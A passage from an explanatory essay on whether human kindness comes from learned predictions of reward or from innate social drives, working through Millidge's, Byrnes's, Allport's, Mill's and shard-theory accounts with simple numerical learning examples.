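In a related example, Byrnes said that working out how to pick up feta by thinking of tofu doesn't make feta seem tasty. A commenter objected that if picking up tofu feels good, picking up feta should too. Byrnes replied that this depends on why it feels good. Someone who enjoys the way the fork slides in has reason to expect the same enjoyment from feta, but someone who only looks forward to the taste of tofu does not. Similarly, someone with no social instincts might be reminded of being punched when he sees Ahmed take a punch, but he dislikes being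 punched because it hurts. He would notice that he wasn't in pain, so seeing Ahmed punched wouldn't bother him.

### The argument in numbers

A very simple predictor can show both Millidge's effect and Byrnes's correction. Suppose that the girl's brain describes each event with three features: eating, self and other. Each feature has a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. "I eat" is then (1, 1, 0), and "he eats" is (1, 0, 1). The predicted reward is:

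w₁ × eating + w₂ × self + w₃ × other

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ start at zero. The brain adjusts them using Rescorla and Wagner's full rule, with the features as cues, so each prediction error changes the weight of every feature that was present.

At first the girl has experienced only her own meals, each of which brings a reward of 1. Eating and self always occur together, so their weights rise equally until the prediction is correct, at (1/2, 1/2, 0). When she first sees her brother eat, her brain predicts a reward of 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. His meal seems half as good to her as one of her own, although his eating has never brought her any reward.

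But no reward comes. If she watches him eat until her prediction for his meals is correct, the weights become (1/4, 1/2, −1/4), and his meals have a value of 0. Her own meals are now undervalued at 3/4. Eating them raises the weights for eating and self again, and this lifts the value of his meals to 1/8. The next time she goes through both kinds of meal, the value of his rises only to 1/32. Eventually the weights settle at (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), which gives:

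- "I eat": 1/3 + 2/3 = 1
- "he eats": 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The feature for eating still has a weight of 1/3 and contributes to both predictions, but the negative weight on "other" cancels it when someone else is eating. The negative weight applies to strangers too, so the girl doesn't have to learn separately that each new person's meals won't feed her.

A real child sees other people eat from the beginning. If the two kinds of meal are equally common and she learns slowly, the value of her brother's meals peaks at about 0.19, well below 1/2, and then fades to zero.

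Byrnes first raised this objection in the comments under *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, using chocolate as his example. He considered some ways the value might survive. One was that the predictor might have no access to information about who is eating. In the example of the girl and her brother, that would leave only the feature for eating. If the two ate equally often, she would value both their meals at 1/2, and nothing would correct this. But she would then be as keen to watch him eat as to eat herself, and hungry children don't behave that way. Byrnes thought it would be difficult for a brain to hide this information from the predictor.

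He also mentioned regularization, a machine learning technique that favours simple predictors over perfectly accurate ones, but he didn't know how it would help. In the example, suppose that the girl's brain minimises the squared errors for one meal of each kind, plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights. The weights then settle at (1/4, 3/8, −1/8). The value of her brother's meals stays permanently at 1/8, but the value of her own drops to 5/8. No size of penalty raises the value of his meals above about 0.13. So a preference for simplicity could preserve a little concern, but it would make the girl misjudge her own meals badly.

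The value can also persist because it is partly correct. If her brother's crying coincides with some trouble of her own a quarter of the time, and her own trouble counts as −1, the value of his crying settles at −1/4. The correlations in Heyes's theory could sustain a shared feeling in this way, but the feeling would fade if those correlations disappeared.

A brain has far more than three features, and it could take much longer to make the correction. But more features also give it more ways to tell two people apart. Another commenter under Millidge's post argued that the difference between self and other is easy to learn and that the brain has plenty of data about it, so strong optimisation would remove the effect. Millidge agreed that it probably would, but he hoped for a first "hook" for caring about others, which further training could extend. He was thinking of artificial agents as well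 as people, including AI systems that might come to represent human experiences much as they represent their own.

### Simulating people without caring about them

Jan Kulveit, who commented on Byrnes's post, had expected a different argument for empathy. In that argument, other people are the most important part of a person's surroundings and are hard to predict. A person's brain is already good at behaving like a human, so using it to simulate others is efficient. The simulation then activates some of the same bodily feelings.

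Byrnes accepts the first half of this. He thinks that people put themselves in others' positions by default, which he calls "empathetic simulation". But it can serve any motive. A kidnapper might use it to work out where his victim will hide. Another commenter said that when he comes from behind to win a strategy game, he imagines his opponent's dismay quite vividly and chuckles. He doubted that a more accurate simulation would change this, because he is reacting to his opponent's feelings rather than simply sharing them.

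Byrnes gave a similar example in a comment on Millidge's post. If Alice had stolen his kettle, he would be pleased to hear that she had burned her fingers on it, even if she was alone and he never saw her again. His pleasure depends on believing that the burn hurt her, so he has to represent her pain as pain. That representation doesn't determine whether he likes the fact that she is in pain.

A later post, *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, suggests why simulated feelings might become real ones. It speculates that early humans first evolved circuits for predicting other apes and then used the same circuits to predict themselves. The brain would then store a prediction of someone else's happiness in the same place as a prediction of its own. Because the brain also tends to make predictions about itself come true, predicting another person's happiness would produce happiness unless some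 signal marked the prediction as being about someone else.

On this account there might be no error to correct, because the prediction brings about the feeling it predicts. But the same process would also keep ordinary mistakes from being corrected, so a girl who expected a biscuit and didn't get one would stay happy. If disappointment can correct her expectations about biscuits, the account needs to explain why it doesn't correct her feelings about her brother. The author also admits being puzzled that people seem to share feelings automatically, when working out what someone thinks takes deliberate effort.

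Even a lasting shared feeling might not lead to kindness. A commenter under Millidge's post said that he would probably not want to eat a burger if he had to watch how the meat was produced. He likes burgers, so he doesn't think about it. A commenter under Byrnes's post observed that people lose very little by ignoring the suffering of someone powerless in the same way, because they don't need to know what that person feels.

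### Why people still flinch

One reaction seems to persist despite the correction. Byrnes commented under Millidge's post that he still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. Seeing this has never hurt him, so his brain should have learned by now that it won't. He thought he might stop cringing if he saw punches every day, but mostly because he would learn to direct his attention elsewhere. Millidge thought it more likely that people get used to such sights. He pointed out that they also get used to pleasant ones, whereas if they were learning where to direct their attention, they would seek out other people's pleasures.

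When a commenter brought up the cringe again in 2024, Byrnes answered that a false alarm of this kind does little harm. Suppose a flash in the corner of your eye comes before a blow to the stomach 2% of the time. If tensing your muscles does 1 unit of harm, and being hit while relaxed does 100 units more than being hit while tense, then tensing at 50 flashes does 50 units of harm and prevents 100 on average. Tensing every time makes sense, even though 49 out of 50 are false alarms, so a learning rule for such reflexes should make only a small correction after each one. Most people also rarely see a real punch at close range, so the corrections are few. Byrnes says that punches on television hardly affect him any more.

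He doesn't think this protects concern. He estimates, without giving a source, that the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide whether to cringe. These judgements have to handle thoughts such as "I'll do X to avoid Y", which become more attractive the worse Y is. A system that can do that should be able to tell Ahmed's stomach from one's own. A commenter under Millidge's post had already noted in 2023 that a flinch does little harm, but that changing one's plans to avoid flinching does a lot, so learning should get rid of that habit. The woman who secretly pays her brother's rent gives up a good deal of money every month. If her concern rested on a mistaken prediction of reward for herself, she would have many chances to find out.

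### What could keep the shared value going

The commenter who made the point about flinching thought that people must have an evolved "nudge" towards empathy. Millidge largely agreed, and said that evolution or further learning could turn the overlap between self and other into kind or unkind behaviour. In reply to Byrnes's chocolate example, he suggested that the brain passes the mistaken prediction to another region, which identifies the other person as a friend or an enemy and then provides a real reward or punishment. A friend's good fortune would become pleasant and an enemy's unpleasant.

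This would solve the problem of correction. If the girl's brain produces a reward of 1/2 whenever her brother enjoys his food, a prediction of 1/2 is correct, so she will go on valuing his meals. Byrnes asked how the region would recognise a friend and exactly how it would turn the overlap into the various social emotions. Millidge had said only that the process might depend on innate or learned algorithms.

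If this reward is innate, it comes from another person's welfare, so the reward function contains a social reward after all. If the brain learns it, something else must have rewarded the learning, and the original question remains unanswered. Byrnes also thinks the overlap may be useful raw material. The girl's concept of happiness, formed from her own case, still applies to her brother after its borrowed value has gone. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes that innate circuits use brief empathetic simulations to detect what other people feel.

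## The view that people have innate social rewards

Millidge didn't explain how the brain might turn a friend's happiness into a real reward. Other researchers think evolution built social rewards directly into the brain. If they are right, kindness doesn't have to develop from rewards like food and warmth, or from a mistaken prediction that experience will soon correct.

### Attachment, care and play

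In *The Nature of the Child's Tie to His Mother* (1958), the British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that sucking, clinging, following, crying and smiling are innate responses that keep a caregiver close. He rejected the idea that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. *Attachment* (1969) treats attachment as a separate system from feeding, one that works rather like a thermostat. If the mother goes too far away or something frightens the child, he cries or runs to her, and he calms down once she is near enough. Bowlby thought this system evolved because it protected infants from predators. He drew on the work of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, whose newly hatched goslings followed the first large moving thing they saw, even if it never fed them. In Bowlby's theory, a baby still has to learn who his caregiver is.

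Jaak Panksepp, an American neuroscientist, looked for such systems in animal brains. His *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) describes seven emotional systems in deep brain regions that all mammals share. One makes parents care for their young, another makes young animals cry out when they are alone, and a third makes them chase and wrestle each other. Panksepp and his colleagues found that rats still play if they lose their cortex soon after birth, so the urge to play can't depend on anything the cortex has learned.

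Bowlby's system explains why a child wants his mother nearby, but not why he would want her to be happy. Panksepp's care system is closer to concern for others, at least for the young, but it responds mostly to things an animal can see, hear, smell or touch. The woman who secretly pays her brother's rent is responding to the thought that he might lose his flat, and she may have that thought when he is hundreds of miles away.

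### The wiring problem

Byrnes mainly tries to explain how such a thought could trigger an innate reward. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and other circuits that the genome specifies.

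A reward for sugar is fairly easy to build this way, because the nerves from the tongue always lead to the same part of the brainstem. A reward that depends on a brother's sadness is much harder to build, because the girl's concepts of her brother and of sadness formed in her cortex after she was born, and different cells might represent them in another child. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* compares the cortex to a huge list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genome can't connect a punishment to the entry for "my brother is sad", because nothing determines in advance which entry that will be.

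Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The genome roughly determines which areas of the cortex handle sights and which handle sounds, but he argues that this isn't precise enough. Hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does, even though the brain represents both facts with the same kinds of data.

The problem would be less severe if the cortex started out with some knowledge. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, for example, argues that infants innately know some things about objects and people. But even an innate concept of a person wouldn't be enough for the brainstem to detect that a particular brother is about to lose his flat.

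### A spider under the bed

Byrnes introduces part of his solution with a simpler case. He thinks the human brainstem has a circuit that produces fear and a negative reward at the sight of something like a skittering spider. But people are also afraid when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. An unseen spider is just as dangerous, but the brainstem cannot detect it directly.

Suppose the girl sees a spider run under her bed, and the sight produces a reward of −10. The thought "there is a spider under my bed" resembles the sight of one, so it starts with a learned value of −6. If only visible spiders produce negative rewards, she gets a reward of 0 each time she thinks about the hidden spider. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten such thoughts reduce the value from −6 to about −0.6. She will soon feel fine about the spider, although it is still there. Byrnes points out in *Social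 drives 1* that she could also make herself feel better by closing her eyes.

Suppose that her brain also learns to predict the fear reaction, and that this prediction can trigger the reaction. When she thinks about the hidden spider, the predictor sends a signal to her brainstem, which responds with a real reward of −6. The thought's learned value is also −6, so the prediction error is zero and she stays wary of the hidden spider.

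In both cases her brain generalizes from spiders she can see to spiders she can't. In the first case, it generalizes only after the reward signal, when it estimates how good or bad the thought is. Later rewards correct that estimate. In the second, it generalizes before the reward signal, so it changes the rewards themselves.

This only helps if the predictor doesn't unlearn its response. A commenter asked Byrnes what would happen if a spider landed on an old exercise bike. He answered that the predictor would treat exercise bikes as weak evidence of danger, and that harmless encounters with other bikes would presumably erase or override this. Real spiders can sustain a fear of spiders, but Byrnes needs another explanation of why the girl's brain would keep responding to her brother's feelings, since they never become her own.

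### From a brother's tears to a reward

The first part of Byrnes's solution is a detector for other members of the species. Nearly all animals have innate ways of mating, fighting or caring for young, so they must have some innate way of recognising their own kind. Byrnes thinks people have circuits that detect faces, voices and ways of walking, among other things. These circuits pick up only rough patterns and make mistakes. When one fires, it triggers what he calls the social attention reflex. For a fraction of a second, the girl's attention moves to her brother and away from the feelings in her own body. A learned predictor can also trigger this reflex when she is only thinking about him.

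The second part is a predictor that learns to recognise feelings. When the girl pays attention to how she feels, her concept of pleasure is active at the same time as the pleasure signal in her Steering Subsystem, and the predictor learns that the two go together. Byrnes compares the predictor to a linear probe, which AI researchers use to find which activity inside a neural network corresponds to a known concept. Her cortex also learns that she tends to smile when she is pleased. When she later sees her brother smile, her concept of smiling activates her concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds.

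Her brain still has to work out whose pleasure this is. Byrnes proposes a gate that opens only during the social attention reflex. The girl's attention has just left her own body, so any concept of a feeling active at that moment probably comes from her thoughts about her brother. The signal that passes through the gate therefore indicates to her Steering Subsystem that someone else seems pleased.

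This is much less than most people mean by empathy, because the girl doesn't have to imagine her brother's situation or feel what he feels. Byrnes also thinks the mechanism works only for feelings. If she realised that her brother was looking at a saxophone, her brainstem couldn't use that information, because it has signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but none for saxophones.

Byrnes had argued against Millidge that the brain would soon learn to tell other people's meals from its own, so he has to explain why the same thing doesn't happen here. He answers that this predictor learns only while the girl is attending to her own feelings. If it predicts a pleasure of 1 when her brother is happy and her own pleasure is 0, the error is −1. But the learning rate is 0 at that moment, so the predictor doesn't change.

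Millidge could not easily fix his own theory the same way. If the girl's brain stopped updating all its estimates of value whenever she attended to other people, she couldn't learn which people were pleasant or dangerous. In Byrnes's account, learning turns off only in a predictor that recognises feelings. The whole account depends on this step, because it keeps concern from fading, but Byrnes doesn't know how the brain does it. He suggests that the brain might suppress the error signal or use a chemical such as acetylcholine to control the learning rate.

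### Friends, enemies and high stakes

The signal that her brother is pleased doesn't by itself make the girl want him to be pleased, so Byrnes adds an innate setting that ranges from friend to enemy. If she regards the other person as a friend, his pleasure is rewarding and his distress is unpleasant, and the effects are reversed if she regards him as an enemy. Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit".

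He also thinks the strength of the reaction depends on arousal, the quick jump in alertness when you notice something important. You may feel equally friendly towards your neighbour and your boss, but your boss's mood affects you more because more depends on it.

A rough formula for this circuit is:

reward = F × A × P

F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. A is arousal, from 0 to 1. P is how the other person seems to feel, from −10 to 10. If the girl's brother is crying, P might be −5. With F at 1 and A at 0.8, his crying gives her a reward of −4. If a rival at school cries in the same way, F is −1 and the reward is +4. If another friend cries at the far end of the playground and A is only 0.1, the reward is −0.5.

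Byrnes doesn't think that real arousal is only a multiplier. Very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

He also doesn't know exactly how the brain decides who is a friend. He suggests that it depends partly on whether thinking about someone feels good, and that it may feel good simply because this person gave you food when you were hungry. In that case, the non-social rewards that Gewirtz and others describe would help determine whom the girl cares about, but she would care about those people because of the circuit.

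### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
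| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

The circuit can make you want approval without detecting whether someone is thinking about you. Suppose Zoe looks you in the eye, or walks up and says hello. Events like these trigger your social attention reflex, and Zoe is almost certainly thinking about you when they happen. If she seems pleased, you get a reward. After many such moments, you come to want Zoe to feel pleased when she thinks about you, which is a wish for approval.

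This could explain why some people care a lot about approval but have little compassion. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people at a distance would get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her. Byrnes predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers tend to have a stronger drive for status relative to compassion, because their arousal responses are weaker. He hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't consider it a strong one.

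Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. He first thought that people want approval mainly from those they like or admire. He now thinks this desire depends more on how important the interaction feels. His nine-year-old son, for example, longs to impress his parents, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

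### Helping and looking away

Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward affects moral reasoning as well as how people treat their friends. The principle that nobody should suffer appeals to people partly because of this reward.

It can also have less attractive effects. *Social drives 1* lists several ways people escape the discomfort of someone else's suffering. They may think about something else, or pay attention to a person's deformities rather than their face. They may persuade themselves that the person is an enemy, unimportant, or really doing fine. Byrnes thinks this is one source of dehumanisation. People can also make the opposite mistake and feel strong concern for something that can't suffer, such as a teddy bear.

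In the example above, the girl gets a reward of −4 if she stays with her crying brother and does nothing. Suppose that giving him her rabbit would bring his mood to neutral, but that losing the rabbit counts as −3. Sharing is then better than doing nothing. But if she goes to another room and thinks about something else, her reward is 0, so leaving is better than either.

For this reason, Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, since it's pleasant to think of oneself as a compassionate person others would admire. Anxiety can also keep someone's attention on a problem they would rather ignore. He adds that love and a separate drive to think about other people may contribute. These suggestions are reasonable, but they mean that an innate reward for other people's happiness doesn't explain kindness by itself.

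The woman who pays her brother's rent in secret gets no approval from others. But Byrnes argues that people can get a reward just by imagining how others would react. When a commenter asked him about guilt over things nobody will ever discover, he answered that people can be sure they won't be found out and still react as if they might be. The woman might feel a little admired in the same way. Even if this feeling kept her paying, admiration wouldn't have to be her aim.

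Approval Reward can also limit what sympathy leads people to do. If happiness were all that mattered to you, you might want to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward pushes people slightly in that direction, but Approval Reward usually pushes harder the other way.

### Could the wish for approval be learned?

People everywhere seem to want others to think well of them. This wish could be innate, or everyone might learn it because being liked brings benefits in every society. In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes calls the second possibility "convergent learning" and rejects it for several reasons. The wish appears early and reliably, its strength varies from person to person, and people can't seem to stop caring what others think of them, even when it has no further consequences.

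Byrnes's other evidence comes from people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who he thinks may deal with others mostly through learned strategies. He says they seek pity to get favours much more often than most people do. Being pitied can be very useful, but it is different from being admired. If other people avoid this strategy because they want admiration for its own sake, that would suggest an innate reward.

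This evidence is suggestive at best. Other people feed and help children from birth, so a wish that appears early could still be learned. Early experiences also differ, which might explain some of the variation between people. The argument about sociopaths relies on Byrnes's impression of how they behave, and he qualifies it with a "maybe".

In 2025 Byrnes added a more theoretical argument. He thinks a person wants something only if a primary reward regularly follows it within about a second, or if the person is consciously thinking of something else it will lead to. People often seek approval without thinking about its later benefits, so he concludes that approval must itself produce a primary reward. But Sutton and Barto's method doesn't need this rule, since it let the girl come to value sharing without thinking about the biscuit each time. Someone who accepts that the brain can learn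 this way can reject Byrnes's argument.

### Anatomy and guesswork

Some of the brain regions in this account have well-established functions. The hypothalamus helps control hunger and many social behaviours. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, processes visual information and helps direct the eyes. The locus coeruleus controls arousal. Byrnes says it has about 30,000 neurons in humans and notes that its activity can rise and fall within half a second, which would be fast enough for the multiplier he proposes.

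The circuit that connects these regions is a hypothesis. Byrnes guesses that the social attention reflex is in the hypothalamus. He is even less sure where to look for the predictor that recognises feelings, and lists several regions of the cortex and part of the striatum. As far as he knows, nobody has found the cell groups for friend and enemy. He expects two groups that inhibit each other, because the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness that way.

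He also says he is very sure about the two-part brain, the innate detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the gate, and much less sure about the compassion and spite circuit. He suggests testing the account by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its cells send their signals, and studying each of those places.

Byrnes was still revising the account in 2026. According to the changelog of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he rewrote the steps from the predictor to the gate in May to remove "errors and muddled thinking". The third version of the preprint came out on 27 May. He left the friend-or-enemy setting and the arousal multiplier largely as they were. In June he added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* saying that very little of the post was still worth reading. He remained confident that the wish for approval comes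 from an innate drive, but wrote that it was "still a mystery to me" how the brain determines and adjusts the friend-or-enemy setting.

In an earlier correction to that post, he applies his argument against Millidge to his own work. He had claimed that if you admire Alice and she skateboards, your good feelings about her will spread to skateboarding and make you want to do it too. He later decided that this wouldn't last, because your brain would learn that thinking about Alice on a skateboard is pleasant but thinking about yourself on one is not.

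### Too many drives?

Anyone who can propose new innate drives can explain almost any behaviour. Besides the compassion and spite circuit, Byrnes proposes separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared, among other things. But he also uses the compassion and spite circuit to explain status-seeking and norm-following, where others might have proposed a separate circuit for each of the four. He finds this elegant, but admits that there was no particular reason to expect it.

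A commenter under *Social drives 1* pointed out that people sometimes envy a friend's success, admire an enemy or feel sorry for a wounded opponent, which doesn't seem to fit the theory. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy setting can change within a second or two, depending on what you are thinking about. In his example, someone who says that Genghis Khan killed a terrible number of people but was a talented leader regards him as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and a friend in the second.

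Byrnes explained envy without appealing to a social drive. If Sally has a juice box and you don't, seeing her drink reminds you of the juice you can't have. You would feel the same frustration if you opened your lunch and found no juice because of a shortage. But the commenter had also quoted Abraham Tesser and colleagues, who wrote in a 1988 paper that someone who outdoes you at something you care about threatens your self-regard more if you are close to them. Frustrated craving doesn't obviously explain why closeness would matter.

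The commenter found these answers plausible but thought Byrnes was "adding more gears" to his model as he went. The commenter suggested experiments, such as measuring brow and cheek muscle activity while people think about a rival's good and bad qualities in quick succession. Byrnes said he knew the danger of making up explanations after the fact, and that some of his answers were only early brainstorming. But he doubted the experiments would settle much, because he could easily explain either result.

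That reply strengthens the objection. If the friend-or-enemy setting can change in a second and nobody can measure it, almost any mixture of feelings is compatible with the theory. Tracing the circuits in animals would test the theory much better, because researchers might fail to find the connections that Byrnes predicts.

### How innate is a drive that has to learn?

The other main objection is that Byrnes's drive depends on a lot of learning. Before the girl can respond to her brother's sadness, she has to form a concept of sadness, connect it with crying and train a predictor on her own feelings. Someone who thinks kindness is learned might ask what the genome still contributes.

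If people had innate detectors for facial expressions, learning would play a smaller role. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposed a version of this idea, in which people might respond unconsciously to expressions too brief to notice. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that if these expressions had been triggering innate reactions many times a day for years, people would have learned to notice them.

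The same commenter worried that learned concepts would be too easy to exploit. If thinking "she's happy" is rewarding, people might convince themselves that everyone is happy. Byrnes replied that people can't choose their beliefs so freely, because the brain learns its picture of the world by trying to predict what will happen. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable can't decide to think otherwise. People sometimes deceive themselves about their friends, but it takes some effort and often fails.

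Byrnes accepts that learning affects the reward. In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* he writes that primary rewards are hard-wired "in a certain sense", but that some of their inputs may be learned. He thinks the girl learns from experience what sadness is and how to recognise it in her brother, but that the genome specifies that a friend's apparent sadness produces a negative reward. She therefore doesn't have to learn that her brother's sadness leads to her own hunger or pain.

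This stretches the idea of a primary reward. If the term covers only signals that an event can trigger without prior learning, Sympathy Reward doesn't qualify, since a newborn couldn't have it in this form. It qualifies only if it is enough that the genome connects the recognised feeling to the reward. The same is true of the fear of a spider that someone has only heard about. Atzil and colleagues could therefore agree with Byrnes about nearly everything a child has to learn, but they would still disagree about whether her brother's happiness becomes rewarding only because people have so often relieved her own needs.

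## The view that motives can outgrow primary rewards

Byrnes, like Atzil and colleagues, uses rewards to explain why a child cares for her brother. Allport thought adult motives could continue without the rewards that started them. If he was right, someone could start being kind to get biscuits and stay kind after the biscuits stopped.

### A learner who never gets a reward

The case against Allport starts from Sutton and Barto's method, in which the learner changes the value of a situation only in response to the error r + gV(s') − V(s). Suppose the girl had no innate drives, so that r was always 0, and everything in her life started with a value of 0. When she shares her rabbit and her mother smiles, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the value of sharing stays at 0. Every later act has the same result. She might still learn which acts lead to smiles and which to scraped knees, but she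 would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

This shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but not that each of her motives must keep depending on one, or that the rewards must be food and warmth. There are also several ways to avoid the argument's conclusion.

Values might not start at zero. Suppose the girl is born valuing smiles at 8, the learning rate is 0.5, and g is 0.9. On the first day, the smile raises the value of sharing to 3.6. But the smile brings no reward, so its own value falls to 4, then to 2 on the second day and 1 on the third. Sharing stays at 3.6 on the second day, drops to 2.7 on the third, and is below 0.1 after ten days. An innate liking of this kind can start a motive, but the girl soon loses both unless something stops her from learning.

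As an exception, two motives could sustain each other without reward, but only in someone who cared about the distant future exactly as much as the present. Suppose two activities always lead to each other, each has a value of 5, and neither brings any reward. If g is 1, the error is 0 + 5 − 5 = 0 every time, so neither value ever changes. If g is 0.9, the error is −0.5 and both values shrink towards zero.

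Some behaviour doesn't need a learned value. A newborn sucks when a nipple touches her mouth, without first learning that sucking is worthwhile. Perhaps evolution could have wired in a kind act the same way, so that a child automatically patted anyone who cried, but she would keep patting even if it made the crying worse. Nor could a reflex guide the woman who secretly pays her brother's rent, because she has to find out what he owes and how to hide the payment.

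Finally, some learning doesn't depend on reward. Lorenz's goslings learned which animal to follow even though it never fed them. Children copy what they see other people do, and may also copy what other people want.

### Money and virtue

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used money to show how a means can become an end. He thought money was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, except for what it could buy. But some people come to want money more than they want to spend it, and that desire can keep growing while their other desires fade. Mill thought the same was true of virtue. People originally desire it only as a source of pleasure and a protection from pain, but by association they can come to want it for itself.

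Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness. He reconciled the two claims by saying that when someone wants money or virtue for itself, it has become part of that person's happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a "naked and glaring contradiction", because Mill admits that people want things other than pleasure and then argues that they want only pleasure.

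Moore's objection is strong if Mill was describing what people aim at, but weaker if he was describing what keeps their desires going. Mill says that people who love virtue for its own sake do so because they find it pleasant to be virtuous, painful not to be, or both. This is close to Garson's view, since the virtuous person's motives no longer depend on the original pleasures but still depend on pleasure.

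It also doesn't explain where the new pleasure comes from. A learned liking for virtue should fade once virtue stops leading to other rewards, unless the liking moves from V to r, so that being virtuous produces a reward of its own. Writing in 1863, Mill described the result of such a change, but the only mechanism he had for it was association.

Mill allowed one exception to the idea that people act only for pleasure. He distinguished desire from will, and thought that a person with settled purposes could carry them out by habit, even when they had come to bring more pain than pleasure. In such cases people may want to do something only because they have already resolved to do it. Mill valued this because other people need to be able to rely on us, and feelings aren't reliable enough. But he thought that a weak will to do right could be strengthened only by making virtue seem pleasant or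 its absence painful, with habit taking over later.

### The sailor who became a banker

Allport went further and argued that each adult motive ran on its own energy, which he called functional autonomy. He was arguing against psychologists such as William McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a short list of instincts. McDougall derived both a philanthropist's kindness and a collector's love of bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport thought motives were far too varied to come from so few instincts.

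One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when high standards lose him money and nobody praises them. Allport also cites research in which factory workers sped up for a bonus and kept up the faster pace after the bonus ended. In another experiment, Willard Olson coated rats' ears with an irritating film. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no remaining irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often.

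These cases show that a motive or habit can outlast its first reward, but not that it can outlast all reward. At sea, the sailor may have had excitement, friends and a sense of freedom as well as wages, and he may still enjoy remembering them. The workman may enjoy imagining what another craftsman would think of his joints. Olson's rats are harder to explain this way, but they may have cleaned their ears out of habit, without wanting to, and Allport acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish whether the habit was permanent.

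Allport expected behaviourists to answer that old cues still trigger the motive. If an angler has always gone fishing on warm June days, a warm June day in the city may be enough to make him want to go. Allport replied that this would make people's interests depend on chance encounters with cues. It wouldn't explain why someone with a strong interest seeks out occasions for it, gets round obstacles and puts other wishes aside. He describes strong interests fairly, but a learner who had come to value fishing highly through reward would also plan and get round obstacles, so this behaviour doesn't show that the value has become independent of reward.

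McDougall's better objection was that if practising something could turn it into a motive, walking and getting dressed ought to be among people's strongest motives, since they practise them every day. Yet people mostly walk to get somewhere. Allport accepted that this was a problem for the psychologist Robert Woodworth's earlier version of the idea, but answered that a skill drives people only while it is incomplete. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose this eagerness once the skill becomes automatic. Allport argued that art, science, religion and love last as motives because nobody ever completes them.

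Kindness would pass this test, since there is always someone else to help. But this answer makes such motives look less autonomous. If unfinished things attract people in general, there may be an innate reward for making progress, and the banker, the scientist and the philanthropist would all be getting it. The answer also doesn't explain why a person takes up one endless task rather than another, such as kindness rather than cruelty.

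Allport says his principle explains socialized behaviour, among other things. He says a child begins life completely selfish and would stay "wolfish and piggish" if her motives never changed. That argument depends on her starting out completely selfish. If Byrnes is right that the genome supplies a reward for a friend's happiness, a child doesn't need to outgrow her innate rewards to become kind.

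### Rewards that shape a motive without being its object

The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a more detailed account in 2022. They think of human values as "shards", according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that reward has built up and that certain situations activate.

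In CHAI's example, a man sees his friend smile, which activates his brain's reward centre. His brain then identifies which of his recent thoughts led to the reward, a process known as credit assignment. It strengthens those thoughts, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes similar ones more likely in similar situations. Over time these influences form something like a friendship shard.

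Here the brain strengthens a thought about the friend. The man doesn't need to know he has a reward centre, so he can end up wanting his friend's company without wanting reward. Pope and Turner can therefore say that reward shapes people's values without being what people value. This claim is about what people aim at, and Byrnes would agree with it. In *Social drives 1* he describes a desire as a concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself, with world peace and a nap as examples.

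Shards could also last because they help decide what a person does, and a learning rule can correct the value of an act only when the person does it. The simple learning rules don't show this effect. Someone who loves an old friend may refuse to go to a party where people will criticize the friend, and so never has the experiences that would weaken the love. This protects motives that people rarely test, but it does much less to protect the motive of the woman who pays the rent, because she tests it every month.

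The friend's smile also raises the problem that came up with Gewirtz. If smiles are rewarding from birth, the friendship shard grew out of a social reward, but if the man had to learn to like them, the example leaves out how he did. Shard theory describes how a brain might develop many values from a few crude rewards, and it would work in much the same way whether or not any of those rewards were social.

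### Wanting what other people want

Rigoli gives the clearest recent version of the view that people acquire new ends. He separates innate incentives, which evolution has made good or bad for nearly everyone, from acquired incentives, which start out neutral and become ends through learning. An acquired incentive has to be more than a means, so someone who wants to go into business only to get rich has not acquired business as an end.

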